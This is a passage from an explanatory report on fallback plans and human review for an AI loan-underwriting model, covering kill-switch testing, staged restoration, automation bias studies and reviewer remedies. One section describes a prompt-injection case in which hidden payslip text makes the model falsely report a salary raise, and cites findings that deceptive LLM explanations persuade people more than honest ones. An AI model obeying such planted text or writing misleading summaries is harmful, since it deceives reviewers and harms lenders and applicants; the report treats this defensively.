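Fallback plans become unreliable over time as the backup supplier retires the version that the lender tested, a password expires, or the one person who knows the procedure leaves. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework suggests testing such plans for higher-risk uses. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America executive, argues in American Banker that a kill switch isn't a control unless it has been tested in production.

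The lender could run the simple system on real applications one morning a quarter, with the model running in parallel, and compare the decisions. It should also time how long staff take from the alarm to the switch, and hold one rehearsal while the person with authority is on holiday. Meghji suggests that boards ask what happens in the first hour after someone notices abnormal behaviour, and that banks log every time staff override, slow or shut off a model, and why. A log with no entries after a year would be suspicious.

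The lender should know what caused the failure and have evidence that the cause is gone before switching back to the model. A day without errors is weak evidence, because an intermittent fault may not have recurred. The model should give its usual results on the stored files, and the lender should permanently add any document that revealed the fault to those files.

The model can then return in stages. For three days it might handle 100 applications a day while the fallback handles the rest, and staff check all 100 against the documents. If the model normally misreads 2% of files, they should find about six errors in the 300. The lender should suspend the model again if they find twelve or more, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. These checks use most of the 120 spare reviews, so a backlog that needs staff has to wait unless the lender pays for overtime.

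The condition for restoring the model should be stricter than the one for suspending it. If the lender suspends the model when mismatches exceed 8% and restores it as soon as they fall to 7.9%, the lender may switch between the model and the fallback several times a day, and every switch leaves more half-finished applications. Requiring mismatches to stay below 5% for two full days avoids this. Someone other than the manager responsible for the queue should confirm that this condition has been met before the model is restored.

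## How well do human reviewers work as the fallback?

The lender relies on staff to decide roughly 80 referred cases a day, to take on more when the model fails, and to check the model's work before the model returns to full use. The rule for referring cases was based on an assumed reviewer error rate of 2%. The actual rate depends on what reviewers see before they decide, how much time they have and how often the model errs.

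### Approval and supervision

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework has two kinds of human control, "in the loop" and "on the loop". At the lender, the staff who approve or decline referred cases are in the loop, and the analyst who monitors the other 920 applications and can intervene is on the loop.

A reviewer with the payslip open can see that $2,215 is two weeks' pay, but cannot tell from one file that the model has misread the same company's payslips all week. The analyst can see that pattern, though usually after the engine has decided many of the cases. A single hostile payslip barely moves any average, so the analyst will miss it. Supervision also needs time between the decision and the harm, which the 24-hour hold on letters provides but an instant payment does not.

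### What people do with a machine's advice

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 732 online workers to each estimate the chance of default on 40 real LendingClub loans. Most workers also saw a statistical model's estimates. Each estimate scored 1 minus the square of its distance from the outcome (0 for repaid, 1 for default), so a perfect score was 1. The last row is calculated from the sample's default rate of 26%.

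| Who made the estimate | Average score |
|---|---|
| People alone | 0.757 |
| People who saw the model's estimate | 0.802 |
| People who gave their own estimate first, then saw the model's | 0.813 |
| The model alone | 0.823 |
| Someone who answers 30% for every loan | 0.806 |

The advice closed about two-thirds of the gap between people and the model. But people who simply saw the advice did slightly worse than they would have by always answering 30%. In four of the five groups with advice, people relied on the model's good estimates no more than on its bad ones. The participants were online workers, and experienced loan officers might do better.

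Wrong predictions can be harder to reject when a language model explains them. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people each decided on ten loan applications, recording a decision on each before seeing the prediction of a conventional model that was right 70% of the time. When their first answer was right and the model was wrong, people who saw only the prediction kept their answer 57% of the time. This fell to 29% for people who also had a dashboard of explanations, and to 11% for people who had a language model explain the prediction in conversation. Each person had at most three chances to resist a wrong prediction, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is large. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, partly because people with explanations also tended to give up more of their wrong answers.

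Even a neutral explanation can make people follow wrong predictions more often. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people saw predictions from GPT-4o and judged whether someone earned above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Adding a neutral paragraph of explanation made people follow the predictions more often but did not make their judgments more accurate, and much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. More persuasive wording did not raise agreement further. The lender's case summaries are neutral paragraphs of this kind.

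Professional training only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced.

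People can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnostic cases with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

One trial with real patients found less deference. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doctors who received a chatbot's assessment wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. This is decent evidence that the doctors did not copy the assessment wholesale, but it does not show that they would have caught a wrong one.

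### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers can follow wrong advice or overlook a problem that the system failed to flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls these errors of commission and omission. A case summary that leaves something out makes errors of omission more likely. According to older research cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people trust automation too much because of how they divide their limited attention. A reviewer with a long queue will give less attention to files that look fine.

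Reviewers defer to the model more when its errors are rare. If the model reads 98% of payslips correctly, a reviewer who handles 20 files a day meets an error only every two or three days. The radiologists had seen just ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones began. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people also defer more when an answer is hard to check. It describes a study of 223 health professionals who, when given wrong advice, were less accurate than they were without any advice.

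Time pressure can cause human reviewers to miss errors even when no AI is involved. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, examined Los Angeles debt cases in which the court ruled for the creditor because the debtor never responded. Court attorneys have about four minutes to check each file, which averages 55 pages, against more than a dozen requirements. The court rejected none of the 92 requests for default judgment in a random sample, although six had defects that should have prevented the judgment.

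Reviewers may also lose skill. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which fluent assistance left people feeling that they understood the material when they had learned the least. A clerk who has spent a year confirming figures that a model extracted from payslips may be slow and unsure when the model fails and the figures have to be extracted by hand.

### When the document has misled the summary

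Suppose an applicant earns $4,800 a month and pays $2,000 on debts. The debt-to-income ratio is 42%, so the engine refers the case to a human reviewer. Text hidden in the payslip makes the model write in its summary that the employer has confirmed a raise to $6,000. Even a careful reviewer will probably approve the loan if they read only the summary. This is a common-cause failure, because the same hidden text has misled both the model and the reviewer.

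A deceptive summary may be more convincing than an honest one. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment in which deceptive explanations written by language models changed people's beliefs more often than honest explanations did. Fluent text can also be wrong without an attacker, as was the credit explanation that Pratama and Tseng audited.

Links to the source documents let reviewers check a model's recommendations. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that recommends whether a debt case meets each legal requirement and supports the recommendation with quotations. Software discards any quotation that it cannot find in the original filing. In a test with 66 law students, those with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, and took 26% less time. The students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but not all.

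On the gravest defects, the assistant helped students mostly by reducing false alarms. Students with the assistant wrongly rejected 9% of valid cases on those grounds, compared with 18% for students without it. They also caught 9 of the 11 cases that the court should have rejected outright, while students without it caught 8.

At the lender, a claim that the employer confirmed a raise would need a supporting quotation from the documents. If the attacker wrote the claim on the payslip, the reviewer would see it and might wonder why it was on a payslip. If the text were white on white, the highlight would fall on a blank part of the page. Quotations do not expose a false salary that looks normal, so the reviewer also needs the payroll record.

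Summaries without such links seem to help little. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI summaries of legal complaints improved neither speed nor quality. AI highlighting in the text cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality.

### Remedies

The lender could ask reviewers to read the payslip and record the income before they see the model's figure. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, deciding first raised the score from 0.802 to 0.813, a very small effect (0.05 standard deviations). Everyone in the experiment by He and colleagues decided first, and many still abandoned correct answers. Deciding first should help more with reading an income than with judging creditworthiness, because the correct income is on the payslip. The lender can also have software compare the two figures and send any conflict to a second person, so that a reviewer can't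 quietly adopt the model's figure.

Showing reviewers the case against the model's answer may also help. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw arguments for both possible answers moved about a third less towards the model's guess, measured in log-odds, and were more accurate when the guess was wrong. For a referred loan, the summary could list the strongest reasons to approve and to decline. But the same model would write both lists, so this does not protect against prompt injection.

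The evidence on explanations looks contradictory because some explanations are easier to check than others. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when checking its answer was easier than doing the task alone. A reviewer can check a highlighted line on a payslip in seconds, but checking a paragraph on why someone is a good risk may take longer than making the original decision.

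Planting known errors would let the lender measure how often its reviewers catch errors. If the model misreads 2% of the 80 files referred each day, reviewers see fewer than two real errors a day, so planting two more would more than double the number. If reviewers caught 40 of the first 50 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably be between 67% and 89%. The software must remove the planted files before any letter goes out.

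Reviewers should learn at once whether they caught a planted error, but feedback on loan outcomes can make their judgments worse. When Green and Chen told people after each estimate whether the borrower had defaulted, their average score was 0.779, lower than the 0.802 for people who received no feedback. Many had started to answer close to 0% or 100%, as if a single default proved that the risk had been high. A misread income has a definite right answer, so feedback on it should not mislead people in this way.

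Evidence for limiting caseloads is mostly indirect. The law students who worked without AI had up to ten minutes per case and caught 8 of 11 fatal defects, while the court spent about four minutes per case and caught none of the six in its sample. The students also had a checklist and recent training, so time was not the only difference. Setting a minimum time per file is a sensible precaution, even if the queue grows.

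The lender can keep staff in practice by having them work without the model's figures on the 40 random files they already check against the documents each day. Green and Chen found some support for alternating between work with and without the model. People who estimated each risk before seeing the model's answer soon made better unaided estimates than people who never saw the model (0.799 against 0.757). They may only have learned the usual range of risk, but that is still useful on a day without the model.

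### What loan officers add

Referring loan decisions to people does not always improve them. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriters, with 6.8% lower default rates. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. A lender that refers its hardest cases to people may therefore be giving them the cases they handle worst, unless they know something the algorithm does not.

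Human reviewers sometimes improve on a model's decisions. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 small-business loans that 24 officers at a Chinese lender approved in 2024. A conventional model made a recommendation, and an officer then spent about half an hour online with the applicant and made the final decision. The average profit was 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 if the lender had followed the model. However, officers reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

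Loan officers added more value when their notes recorded information the model lacked, such as relatives willing to support the business or the reason for a lawsuit. They added less when the borrower came from their home town, when they lagged behind colleagues in approvals, and around holidays. Approving a loan during the busiest hours cost about 0.23% of the amount lent, slightly more than the officers' average gain of 0.21%.

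The average gain is less certain than these patterns. It came mainly from larger loans, and the estimate assumes that borrowers would have defaulted equally often under the model's terms. Larger loans could be a much worse choice in a recession.

Officers add the most when they override the algorithm rarely and for a good reason. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on loan evaluation in which people working with an algorithm did better than either people or the algorithm alone. Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from a small number of corrections and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators who could see the algorithm's reasons chose better moments to disagree, typically when those reasons contradicted each other, but did not disagree much more often. In *1 +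 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang's field experiment at an Asian microloan company, evaluators did best when they had both plentiful information about the case and the machine's explanations.

### When reviewers add more errors than they remove

Let *e* be the model's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of its correct answers that they wrongly change. Review reduces the number of errors only if

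*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Having staff re-decide every file could do more harm than good, even if the lender could afford it. Suppose the model misreads 20 of 1,000 files and reviewers correct 60% of those errors, or 12. If they also introduce errors into 2% of the 980 files the model read correctly, they add about 20, and the total rises from 20 to about 28. To break even, they must spoil no more than about 1.2% of the correct files. If the lender sends them only files on which the model is wrong 20% of the time, they can spoil up to 15% of the correct ones before they do net harm.

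Counting errors leaves out some of what human reviewers contribute. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study with a large European savings bank, found that giving a banker the final say over AI investment advice did not lower the quality of the advice. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker had been involved, especially on riskier decisions, and were better off as a result.

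A named reviewer can also be held accountable for a decision, which changes how people work, though not always for the better. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to count defaults in its officers' evaluations. Chen and colleagues found that outside information then added more to profits and home-town ties did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the model did more damage.

The lender's reviewers are probably most valuable when they handle appeals. If the model mistook an applicant's two-weekly pay for monthly pay, the applicant can point out the mistake and a clerk can confirm it from the payslip in a minute. Some countries require an appeal route by law. But appeals help only applicants who know what figure the lender used, and they correct only wrongful refusals, since nobody appeals against a loan they should not have received.
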